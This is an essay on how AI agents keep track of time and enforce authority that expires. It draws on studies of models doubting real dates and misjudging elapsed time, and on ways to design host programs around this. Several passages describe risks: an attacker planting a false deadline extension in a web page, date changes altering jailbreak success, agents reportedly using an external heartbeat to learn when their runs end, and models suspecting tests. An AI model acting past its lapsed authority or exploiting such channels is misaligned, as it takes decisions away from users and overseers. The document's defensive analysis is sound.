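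Gemini 3 had no internet connection at first, and it accepted that the year was 2025 once it could look up current information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025). It then said it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025).

Karpathy's model had the correct year in its input but rejected it in favour of the year implied by its training, which is a different problem from lacking the date. An agent that did the same would treat a lease that had just ended as having more than a year left, and telling it the time again might not help.

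Search doesn't always convince a model of the current date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, quotes summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as it answered questions about current events. The post describes how the model found genuine news from 2026 and took it for satire, simulation or an alternative reality. In one case, the reasoning suggested that the question was testing how the model handled scenarios set in the future. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model took this as further evidence of a test. Another summary listed a wrongly set system clock among the possible explanations.

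According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. The examples come from one user, who chose them to illustrate the problem, and a summary of a model's reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer. The examples still show a risk for authority that expires. A model that answers questions "as if" it were 2026 can give correct answers about the news while treating the date as fictional. If the same model held a lease, it might treat the expiry as fictional too, even though its bookings and payments were real.

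A commenter on the post speculated that this suspicion might be a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Some suspicion of dates is useful, because if a model accepts any date, a falsified clock could convince it that its authority never ends.

A model can't be running before the text it learned from existed, so a stated date earlier than its training cutoff must be wrong. Gemini 3 rejected dates after its cutoff, but any such date is possible, and a model has no good reason to reject one just because the news from that time is unfamiliar.

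Zahran and colleagues found little sign that models apply such a rule. They tested six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on ordinary questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects, changing only the date in the system prompt. Two of the dates, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, are earlier than every model's cutoff and are ones that a misconfigured clock might supply. The models did about as well with them as with randomly chosen dates from 2024 to 2026. The questions had nothing to do with the date, so the models had little reason to comment on it, but a developer watching only their performance would not have noticed that the clock was wrong.

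Two Llama models reacted to some odd dates, but not consistently. Zahran and colleagues used a search program to find the dates that changed the models' output most. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1's score on general-knowledge questions by 36.5 percentage points, and dates in 1941 and 1963 had a smaller effect on Llama 3.2. The models often produced refusals that disputed the date, sometimes citing a mismatch with their December 2023 cutoff. But when the researchers kept the day at 14 July and tried years from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1's score on the same questions never fell by more than 5.2 points. The reaction depended on the exact date rather than its distance from the present, so nobody could rely on it to detect a wrong clock.

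### What developers tell their models

Anthropic tells its models to expect a gap between their knowledge and the present. *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its page with the system prompt for its apps, says the model's knowledge is reliable up to the end of January 2026. The prompt tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would answer someone from the current date, which the software fills in. The model should neither confirm nor deny claims it can't check about later events.

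This guards against the behaviour Karpathy saw, because an informed person from January wouldn't call news from November a trick. However, the advice is about facts and doesn't mention deadlines. To apply an expiry, the model has to use the other person's date rather than the January one.

Anthropic sometimes also adds particular events to the system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about a suspension of access to two other Claude models in June 2026, after Opus 5's cutoff. In it, Anthropic instructs the model to confirm that the suspension happened.

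These prompts are for conversations with consumers. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, as Willison (2026) noted in September. Time limits are more likely to matter for these products, which handle longer tasks on a user's computer, but the published prompts don't show what date information the products give the model.

Google advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to include a line in their system prompts telling the model to follow the current time it has been given when it writes search queries, and to "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another suggested line states that the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. Google's advice suggests that supplying the date alone was not always enough.

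The reminder will become wrong on 1 January 2027. If a developer forgets to change it, the prompt will contain both the correct date from the clock and a written statement that it is still 2026. A model that follows the written statement will be a year behind and will treat authority that has just lapsed as if it had a year left. The program should fill in the year from a clock, as it does for the rest of the date.

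Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model may go back to its training data instead of following the prompt. Google's example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional, and its remedy is to state that the supplied information is the only source of truth. The model might treat a true date long after its training cutoff as the same kind of contradiction, so a developer could use similar wording for the date.

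Developers can also create a conflict by accident when the company that runs the model adds a date of its own. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes testing an agent that had to behave as if it were 6 February 2026, when the real date was 12 February. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026) gives the results for four models:

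| Model | Date reported | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 February | high |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 February | high |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 February | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 February | high |

GPT-5 mini explained that the developer's instruction conflicted with OpenAI's system message, and that it followed the system message. It had applied OpenAI's ranking of instructions to a question of fact, which gave the true date only because OpenAI's date was correct. The developer had asked the models to pretend, so the other three weren't necessarily confused about the real date, and the post reports only one answer from each. But a model could also prefer a date that a developer had left in a prompt by mistake. If that date were six days old, the model would keep working for six days after a deadline, and its stated confidence wouldn't reveal the error.

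The date can affect behaviour unrelated to time. In tests by Zahran and colleagues, switching between two plausible dates changed whether a model answered correctly on a median of 6.6% of questions. Moving the date by one day had this effect on 4.3%, about as many as were affected by changing how many questions the computer processed at once. Gains and losses mostly cancelled out, so overall scores moved by about two percentage points.

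The date also affected safety tests. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that had made a Llama model produce harmful answers under one date. Under eight other plausible dates, between 15% and 32% of the prompts no longer produced harmful answers. None of the 11 widely used testing programs the researchers examined fixes the date by default.

An agent that stops when its authority expires in a test on Monday may not stop in the same test on Tuesday. The test should cover many dates, including some well after the model's training cutoff and some on either side of New Year, and record the date the model received each time.

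## How an agent learns that time has passed

The date a model has at the start of a task will be wrong after midnight unless something updates it. A two-hour gap before the next message looks the same as a two-second gap unless the model's input includes the time.

An agent can learn that time has passed from a date at the start of the session, timestamps on messages, a clock tool, or the files and web pages it reads.

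### Opening dates that go stale or get lost

In *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* (2026), a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that the agent relied on an outdated date. On 23 June, the user asked it in Japanese to handle "today's" portion of work kept in folders named by date. The agent worked on the 22 June folder until the user corrected it. According to the report, the date the agent receives at the start of a chat stays the same even if the chat continues for days.

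If the London booking session opened on 5 December, the agent's prompt would still give that date on 7 December, so the deadline of 18:00 on 6 December would appear to be a day away.

A model can process only a limited amount of text, so host programs often replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. In the Cursor report, the summary still pointed to the previous day's folder. A summary could also leave out when the user granted authority, and then even an agent with a correct clock couldn't work out when the 24 hours end.

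Software may discard part of a session's history because the user has been away. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug then repeated the clearing on every later turn, and the model seemed forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The bug didn't specifically concern dates, but if the model had worked out in its reasoning that its authority ended at 18:00, it would have lost that result after an idle period, when the deadline might already have passed.

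An agent can also resume work with nobody present. In August, Anthropic (2026) added an option to Claude Code's desktop app that retries an interrupted turn when the user's session limit resets. An agent whose authority ends at 18:00 might be stopped by the limit at 17:30 and resume when it resets at 19:00. The latest time in its conversation would still be 17:30 or earlier.

### Timestamps, clock tools and dates in files

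Adding a timestamp to every message keeps the date current only while messages keep arriving, and a single user message can start hours of work. If the host program timestamps only the user's messages, the latest timestamp in the London conversation could be from the approval at 18:00 on 5 December, however long the agent has been working. The program needs to timestamp tool results as well.

A clock tool gives the current time, but only when the model calls it. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents*, Cursor users discuss an agent that wrote the wrong date into documents. One user suggests telling the model to get the date from the computer's command line. Another advises never trusting a model to know the date, even if the user gave it the date earlier in the session.

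The model may also call the tool too late. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work for set periods and gave them all a clock. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds for a chemistry question but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It measured the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that timed a lease this way would extend its authority by the time it spent working before it first checked the clock.

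Files contain dates too. In preliminary tests, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found evidence of the time in every log they examined, such as file dates and the durations that testing programs print. Many agents searched their own logs for this evidence. But file dates can be wrong by accident. The researchers' software dated every file in one group of submissions 1 January 1970. This made 14 of 47 programs fail to build, because a packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980.

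Dates on web pages are even less reliable. A saved copy of a travel site may show when it was saved, and an attacker can write a false time into a page, perhaps with a notice that the user has extended the deadline. An agent that takes the latest date it has read as the current time could act after its deadline or stop too early.

### Deciding when to check again

Correct timestamps help only if the model uses them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to live auctions. In each conversation, the agent had already used a tool, for example to look up a train's delay. After a gap, the user asked a related question, and the agent could either answer from the earlier result or call the tool again.

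The researchers gave each of 1,864 conversations three different gaps. For fast-changing subjects these averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours, and for slow-changing ones three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again in each case. The test used the 3,016 cases in which they had a clear preference. Cheng and colleagues scored models as follows:

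`score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases in which the model calls the tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it doesn't)`

A model that always calls the tool is right in one kind of case and wrong in the other, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often in both kinds of case when they had timestamps, so they became more cautious but not much better at telling the two apart.

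Most models did no better when the researchers also stated how much time had passed, and the few that improved gained only 1% to 4%, so the problem wasn't mainly arithmetic. The researchers could read the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and it mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

An agent's last reading of its remaining time goes out of date like any other tool result. If it learns at 12:00 that it has six hours left and next acts at 19:00, it should check again, which Cheng and colleagues' models often failed to do in similar situations. An expiry is easier in one respect, because the agent only has to compare the time with a fixed limit, whereas those models had to judge how quickly a train delay or a hotel's availability might change.

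A general instruction to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but made little difference to most others. Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues used 50 of the scenarios to train five small open models to prefer the responses people had chosen, and all five improved greatly on the other 26. The largest had eight billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would help larger models.

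### Text length as a clock

Models sometimes use the amount of text as a measure of time. Cheng and colleagues found that models called tools more often in conversations with more turns, even among conversations with similar time gaps.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested the link directly. They showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. With no information about time, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly when they relied on length. The researchers then added timestamps, some of which showed the longer answer taking less time. In the hardest version, they also gave the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer. The table shows how often the models chose the answer that the timestamps supported:

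| Model | Timestamps match length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradiction, with token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama 70B | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 72B | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they nearly always followed the timestamps. The others often relied on length instead of the timestamps.

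The length of a text is a fair guide to how long a model took to write it, but it doesn't measure waiting. A user who takes six hours to reply "yes" adds one word to the conversation. A booking agent may spend most of its 24 hours waiting for people and websites, so it would greatly underestimate how much time had passed if it judged by length.

### Estimating how long a task took

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long they would take to complete each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a document. GPT-5's estimates averaged 7.0 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times. The headline finding that models overestimate by four to seven times applies only to these two, because the other two, both smaller open models, usually guessed too low, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration.

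The models seemed to judge how long a task takes by how hard it sounded. Garikaparthi assembled 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task was quicker, and GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of them.

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six longer tasks that required tools, such as building a web page or correcting a program, and asked afterwards how long each had taken. Four of GPT-4o's six tasks ran for about ten minutes (609 to 616 seconds), but it estimated that they had taken between about 6 and 31 seconds. GPT-4o completed only a third of its tasks, so a time limit probably cut these four off before they were finished. The results are weak evidence about long tasks that succeed, but they still matter because a stuck agent's authority needs to expire too.

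GPT-5 completed each of the six tasks in 41 to 75 seconds but mostly overestimated their duration. It estimated about half an hour for one that took 67 seconds.

Either error would make authority granted for a set duration end at the wrong time. If the limit were 24 hours, an agent that counted ten minutes as 30 seconds would take 20 days to reach it, while an agent with GPT-5's largest overestimate on a successful task would stop after 51 minutes.

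More recent models do better when their session contains clues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three of them how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. With the session history intact, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit clues, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the errors of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 rose to about 2.6. Short science questions accounted for most of the two OpenAI models' error. Without those questions, the typical errors were factors of 1.4 to 2.0. Even underestimating elapsed time by a factor of 1.4 would extend a 24-hour lease to about 34 hours.

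### Working for a set time

The main experiment in *AgentTime* comes closest to testing a time limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and told agents to work on each task for the whole of a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer that the agent could not access measured each run.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
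|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long the researchers asked it to work. Given the shortest period requested for each task, it worked longer than asked 79% of the time. Given the longest, it stopped early 89% of the time. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Astra remained when the researchers ran Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's host program and Astra in Anthropic's.

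Astra shows that a current model with a clock can follow a time instruction closely, though the model still finished late in about a third of its runs. Most of these were small overruns on the shortest requests, which matter little for a 24-hour lease but would matter for a one-minute lease.

Unlike a lease, which permits stopping early and forbids acting late, the instruction told agents to keep working until the time was up, so stopping early counted as a failure. The agents also lost no authority when the period ended.

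The other studies don't test expiry either. Their tasks were to estimate a duration, compare two answers or choose a next step, so they don't show whether an agent with unfinished work stops when its authority ends. A direct test would give an agent a task too long for its lease, leave its tools working after the lease expired, and count the actions it took after that point. Some agents would be told before every action how much time was left, and others would be told only the original limit.

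The host program should set the timer that stops an agent, rather than rely on the agent to schedule its own stop, because current agents are unreliable at arranging future actions. *Words to World* (2026) reports results on 15 tasks with timing requirements in a simulated home. Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements on ten tasks, and Astra and Sol each did so on eight. In some runs, another agent program never set up the future actions that the task needed.

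### Elapsed time through a hidden channel

A host program can also give a model the time without writing it in the conversation. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, added a small set of trained parameters to a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and left its original parameters unchanged. Their software turns the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers. From these, the added parameters calculate a scale `γ` and a shift `β`, which modify the values `h` that the model passes from one layer to the next:

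`new h = h + α × (γ × h + β)`

The factor `α` controls the strength of the effect. It starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before, and training then adjusts `α`.

The prompt described a situation, such as stored data that expires after an hour, and the model chose one of four actions, such as reusing the data or refreshing it. The right choice depended on both the description and the elapsed time.

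| Source of the elapsed time | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel | 93.1% |
| Hidden channel set to zero | 55.1% |
| Hidden channel with another example's time | 33.2% |
| Time written in the prompt, with training | 98.9% |
| Time written in the prompt, no training | 37.4% |
| Ordinary code that applies the rule | 100% |

The model clearly used the hidden time, but the version trained on written timestamps did better. The untrained model scored no better with a written time than with none. The model is small, so this result is weak evidence about leading models.

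The hidden channel offers some protection against planted text. When the prompt contained a false time, the model chose the action that matched the true hidden time in about 91% of cases. But it followed a wrong hidden time almost as often, so a falsified system clock would still mislead it. It also scored only 51% when tested on usage quotas alone, which it had seen in training only in combination with other limits. A model trained on other kinds of time limit might therefore not apply the same skill to a lease.

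Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple checks of expiry, such as the one an agent's lease needs.

### Supplying the time remaining

An agent can't enforce a duration expiry by its own sense of time. The host program should calculate how much authority remains:

`time remaining = length of lease − time since the grant − safety margin`

For the London booking with a ten-minute margin, the result at 15:40 UTC on 6 December is 24 hours minus 21 hours 40 minutes minus 10 minutes, or 2 hours 10 minutes. The program should measure the time since the grant with a clock that keeps counting while the machine sleeps. It should also keep the record of the grant outside the conversation, so that the record isn't lost or changed when the conversation is summarized.

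Before each call to the model, the program running the agent can add a line such as "You may act for another 2 hours 10 minutes" near the end of the input and delete the previous version. The model then sees only the current figure and doesn't need to call a tool or subtract times. After the model replies, the program recalculates the remaining time before each action and refuses the action if no time remains.

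*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) gives some evidence that stating the time remaining in each message helps agents meet a deadline. Pairs of AI agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told only the total time at the start, 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) ended in a deal. When every message also gave the seconds remaining, 97 did (32%). The same model reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns, so it could negotiate well enough but handled clock time badly.

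In later tests, Sehgal and colleagues compared the countdown with two alternatives. One repeated the original limit in every message, and the other told the model to work out the remaining time itself. They ran each alternative alongside its own comparison groups:

| Deals reached, first comparison | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 40.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
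| Limit repeated | 47.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Countdown | 68.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |

| Deals reached, second comparison | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated once | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Model tracks time | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Countdown | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

The countdown helped all three models. Repeating the limit helped less, and asking the model to track time worked very well for one model but made another perform slightly worse. In the original experiment, though, the countdown made a statistically significant difference for only five of ten model configurations. The software also ended every negotiation at the deadline, so these results measure how well the models used the remaining time, not whether they would stop when it ran out.

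A countdown may also make an agent hurry. The odds that GPT-5.1-chat-latest would accept a given offer were more than six times higher when it could see the seconds remaining. The offers were worth about the same, but a booking agent might accept a poor fare at 17:50 that it would have refused at noon.

To decide whether to start another booking, the agent also needs to know how long it will take. The agents in *AgentTime* typically misjudged task durations by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, usually guessing too high. Garikaparthi suggests keeping records of how long each type of task has taken. The host program can add these figures to the prompt and use them to check whether enough time remains to start an action.

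Telling an agent exactly when its authority ends could help it plan ways around the limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 investigation by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, which reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs had used an external heartbeat to find out when their runs would end. Withholding the time would be a weak defence because agents can often read a clock or search their logs for dates. It would also make honest agents worse at finishing on time. The host program can safely share the countdown if it also keeps the credentials and refuses late actions itself.

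## What an agent should do when it cannot tell whether its authority has lapsed

A host program can calculate how much authority remains only if it knows the current time. It may not know the time after a long pause or when the network blocks every time server. The agent then has to decide whether to act or stop using whatever evidence of the date it has.

### What a dated message proves

Suppose an agent's authority lasts until the end of 31 December 2026. The agent resumes after a pause of unknown length with no working clock, and the current date is equally likely to be any day from July 2026 through June 2028. Six of those 24 months come before the expiry, so the chance that the authority is still valid is 25%.

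The agent then finds a signed message from the issuer dated 1 November 2026. If the date is right, the present can't be earlier, which rules out the first four months. Only two of the remaining 20 months come before the expiry, so the chance that its authority is still valid falls to 2/20, or 10%. This is true even if the issuer encourages the agent in the message to carry on, unless the issuer also renews the authority.

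A trustworthy message dated 5 January 2027 would reduce to zero the chance that the agent's authority is still valid. But no date on a message can raise that chance to 100%, because the agent could be reading the message a year after the issuer wrote it.

To confirm that its authority is still valid, the agent needs a fresh reply from a time server. Suppose it sends the server a nonce and 40 seconds later receives a signed reply that contains the nonce and gives the time as noon on 15 December 2026. Apart from any error in the server's clock, the present time is between 12:00:00 and 12:00:40, so the authority has more than 16 days left. If the agent had found the same date on a message of unknown age, the chance that its authority was still valid would be about 3%.

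The figure of 10% assumes that the lack of any later message is not evidence of the date. If the issuer writes often, it could be. Suppose messages arrive at random at an average rate of `λ` a month, and the latest is the one from 1 November. Short gaps are then more likely than long ones, and the chance that the authority is still valid becomes:

`P(valid) = (1 − e^(−2λ)) / (1 − e^(−20λ))`

This gives 86% at one message a month and 21% at one every ten months. But the calculation fails if messages can't reach the agent because its machine is paused or its network connection is broken, and these are also the usual reasons an agent doesn't know the date. An agent that has just resumed should not take an empty inbox as a sign that little time has passed.

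### Clocks that disagree

Suppose the agent has four readings of the date. The operating system's clock, the timestamp in its prompt and the date on a new log file all show 30 December 2026, and a reply from a travel website shows 2 January 2027. The agent has only two clocks to compare, because the host program copied the prompt's timestamp from the operating system's clock, which also supplied the date on the file.

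Suppose the agent starts with no view on whether its authority has expired, and each clock has a 5% chance of being wrong about it. Each independent clock then changes the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. If three independent clocks indicate that the authority is still valid and one indicates that it has expired, the odds are 19³/19, or 361 to 1, that it is still valid. With one clock on each side, the odds are even.

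The agent should count independent time sources rather than readings, but it often can't tell where a reading came from. The Gaithersburg time servers, for example, shared one clock. The operator of the agent's machine can more easily find out which sources are independent and list them in advance.

A signed document can sometimes settle a disagreement between two clocks. If the agent holds a receipt that an airline signed and dated 1 January 2027, then either the clock showing 30 December 2026 is slow or the airline's clock was fast. Accidental errors tend to make the date seem earlier than it is, because pauses, restored snapshots and training cutoffs all have this effect. If there are no signs of tampering, the clock showing the later date deserves more weight.

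An agent whose clock reports its own error is in doubt about its authority when the expiry falls between `earliest` and `latest`, the clock's bounds on the current time. An agent with only dated documents has a value for `earliest` but none for `latest`, so it can never establish that its authority is valid. Under the holder's rule for leases, an agent in doubt stops, as it would if its authority had lapsed. That is right when another agent is about to take over, but stopping can also cause harm.

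### Weighing a late action against an early stop

Let `p` be the chance that the authority has lapsed, `V` the loss if the agent stops while it is still valid, and `H` the harm if the agent acts after it has lapsed. The average cost of acting is `pH`, and the average cost of stopping is `(1 − p)V`. Acting costs less when:

`pH < (1 − p)V`

`p < V / (V + H)`

If a late action is 20 times as bad as an early stop (`V` = 1 and `H` = 20), the agent should stop when the probability that its authority has lapsed (`p`) is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. An agent that is 95% sure it still has authority should therefore stop. After the message of 1 November, `p` is 90%, so the agent should act only if an early stop is more than nine times as bad as a late action.

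The threshold depends heavily on the action, as these invented figures show:

| Action | Loss from an early stop | Harm of a late action | Act if `p` is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve a hotel with free cancellation | $60 | $5 | 92% |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | $150 | $1,200 | 11% |
| Delete the only copy of an archive | $20 | $50,000 | 0.04% |

At `p` = 50%, the formula supports reserving the hotel but not buying the flight.

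The formula compares only acting and stopping, but the agent may also be able to find out. If a check costs `C` and gives a certain answer, it is the best choice when:

`C < min(pH, (1 − p)V)`

With `V` = 1, `H` = 20 and `p` = 3%, the average loss is 0.6 from acting and 0.97 from stopping, so the formula favours acting. Any check that adds a loss of less than 0.6 is better still. A check is worth most when `p` is at the threshold, where acting and stopping have the same average loss. A request to a time server adds almost no loss, so an agent should rarely need to guess before it has tried one.

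### The case against letting the agent decide

An agent that applies this formula judges how long its own authority lasts, using three numbers it supplies itself. Developers train agents to complete tasks, which could lead an agent to overestimate `V`, the cost of stopping. If it sets `V` at 10 when the true value is 1, its threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. Its estimate of `p` will be far too low if it mistakes its training cutoff for the current date. An issuer sets an expiry partly to limit the damage from an agent's bad judgement, but the formula makes the expiry depend on that judgement.

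Copies of an agent also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 5,000 copies each estimate a 4% chance of a lapse, with `V` = 1 and `H` = 20, so all of them act. If their clocks fail independently, about 200 copies act late and the total harm is around 4,000. If they share one clock, there is a 4% chance that all 5,000 act late, causing a total harm of 100,000. The average harm is the same in both cases, and the formula uses only the average. An issuer may care much more about the rare disaster, especially if the harm grows faster than the number of late actions, as it would if the copies emptied a shared budget.

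The objection that I find hardest to fit into the formula concerns authority itself.

When a permission ends, the decision goes back to the issuer. An agent that makes a booking after that point, even at a good price, takes the decision away from the user, who may have changed plans or want to choose personally. In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which models should not pursue autonomously. It says models should follow the chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case.

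In the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to treat a prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made (quoted in Mowshowitz). A user who has renewed an agent's authority nine times will probably renew it again, but the agent doesn't have a tenth renewal until the user gives one.

### The case against always stopping

Stopping whenever there is doubt can also do harm. An agent that stops while moving data between two systems may leave both unusable, and one that stops monitoring a patient may miss an emergency.

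A strict rule also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the agent. The attacker can create doubt just by blocking the true time, which is easier than supplying the convincing false time needed to extend the agent's authority. This matters less for an agent that books travel, because cutting off its connection would prevent the bookings anyway. It matters more for an agent that works on a local machine and could otherwise carry on without a network.

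The formula doesn't solve this problem. An attacker who knows roughly where an agent's threshold lies can supply evidence that pushes `p` above or below it.

The issuer can answer most of these objections by doing the calculation in advance. For each type of action, the issuer estimates the harm of acting late and the harm of stopping early, then decides whether the agent may perform that action while in doubt. The agent then only has to determine whether it is in doubt and follow the issuer's list. It doesn't set `V`, `H` or `p`, and an attacker who creates doubt can cause only an outcome that the issuer has already judged acceptable.

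### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which contains the shutdown timer rule, allows no exceptions to an agreed scope, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest. If the assistant can't finish within the scope, it should tell the user and seek approval for a new one.

That covers an agent that knows its authority has expired. OpenAI gives more general advice for an agent that is uncertain. When a user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise the irreversible damage a misunderstanding could cause. When the source of an instruction is unclear, it should ask before doing anything potentially harmful. If it is still uncertain, it may make reasonable assumptions, provided the result is acceptable across the plausible scenarios.

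This last test works well for an expiry because the agent has only two cases to check, valid authority and lapsed authority, and doesn't need to estimate the probability of either. Comparing fares is acceptable in both cases, but buying a non-refundable ticket is acceptable only if the authority is still valid.

Under the 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should weigh the usefulness of earlier context against the risk that it is out of date, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. If something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. An agent with a lease could similarly ask after an interruption that might have outlasted its authority, without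 asking before every payment.

Two other parts of the revision limit how an agent can respond to doubt. Mowshowitz reports that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating, so a booking agent shouldn't pass a doubtful purchase to a sub-agent. A model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the situation looks like a test. That would apply to a model that suspects the date in its prompt is fictional.

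Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its Claude models to have, and it rejects help given in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way". But it also says that firm rules work better when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. An irreversible action under a doubtful lease can meet all three conditions, while searching for hotels meets none, so this reasoning supports a firm rule for the irreversible action and judgement for the search.

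Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, such as an instruction to stop, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. An expiry is in effect an instruction to stop that the issuer gave in advance. On long tasks, they want Claude to look for ways to ask a person without halting all work, to keep its choices reversible, and to be especially careful just before a destructive action.

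The January 2026 text separately covers compromised principals. (Claude's principals are those whose instructions it acts on: Anthropic, the businesses that use its models, and users.) If Claude has strong evidence that someone has taken over this hierarchy, for example by stealing the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive, but it still shouldn't deceive anyone or resist being shut down. A gap in an agent's clock is much weaker evidence of a takeover and usually has an innocent explanation. Even an agent with good reason to suspect a forged clock should stop and report it, not try to take control of the machine that supplies the time.

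### Fail-closed design

Security engineers often design a check to fail closed, meaning that access ends if the check returns no result. Zof AI applies this to agents and compares it to the control in a locomotive cab that brakes the train when the driver lets go. Before each action or small batch of actions, the agent confirms that its input is fresh, its lease is valid and nobody has ordered it to stop. If a check returns no result in time, the agent stops instead of retrying indefinitely.

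Stopping works only if the stopped state is safe. Vertiq's *Timeout* describes motor modules that stop and disarm if they receive no new command for a set period while spinning. This is harmless on a workbench, but stopping a motor that is keeping a drone in the air may cause a crash, so the drone needs to land first.

Cocotec's programming tutorial *Lesson 7* shows how a software component can delay its own termination until it has completed a series of actions, for example to leave the whole system in a safe state. The component accepts no further calls from its clients during this period. The design must also guarantee that the component eventually terminates, and Cocotec's tool reports an error if the design doesn't. Both restrictions suit an agent that is winding down, because without them it could keep accepting work or never finish.

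### What the law says about human agents

People who act for others can face the same uncertainty. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US common law on the subject, if a principal (the person for whom an agent acts) dies or revokes the agent's authority, the authority ends only when the agent has notice. An agent who signs a contract an hour after the principal has died, with no reason to know of the death, still has authority under this rule.

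Under the Restatement, if the two sides agreed on a deadline, the agent's authority ends as they agreed, even if the agent has not learned that the deadline has passed. The agent already knows the deadline and is responsible for knowing when it arrives. Notice also includes facts that a person has reason to know, so an agent that ignored a letter dated after the deadline could hardly claim not to know that it had passed.

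The analogy is limited, since the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. The notice rule partly protects human agents from liability for acting in good faith, and a program has no such liability. But the law also protects outsiders. If an airline reasonably believes that an agent still has authority, the user may have to pay for a ticket that the agent bought after its authority lapsed.

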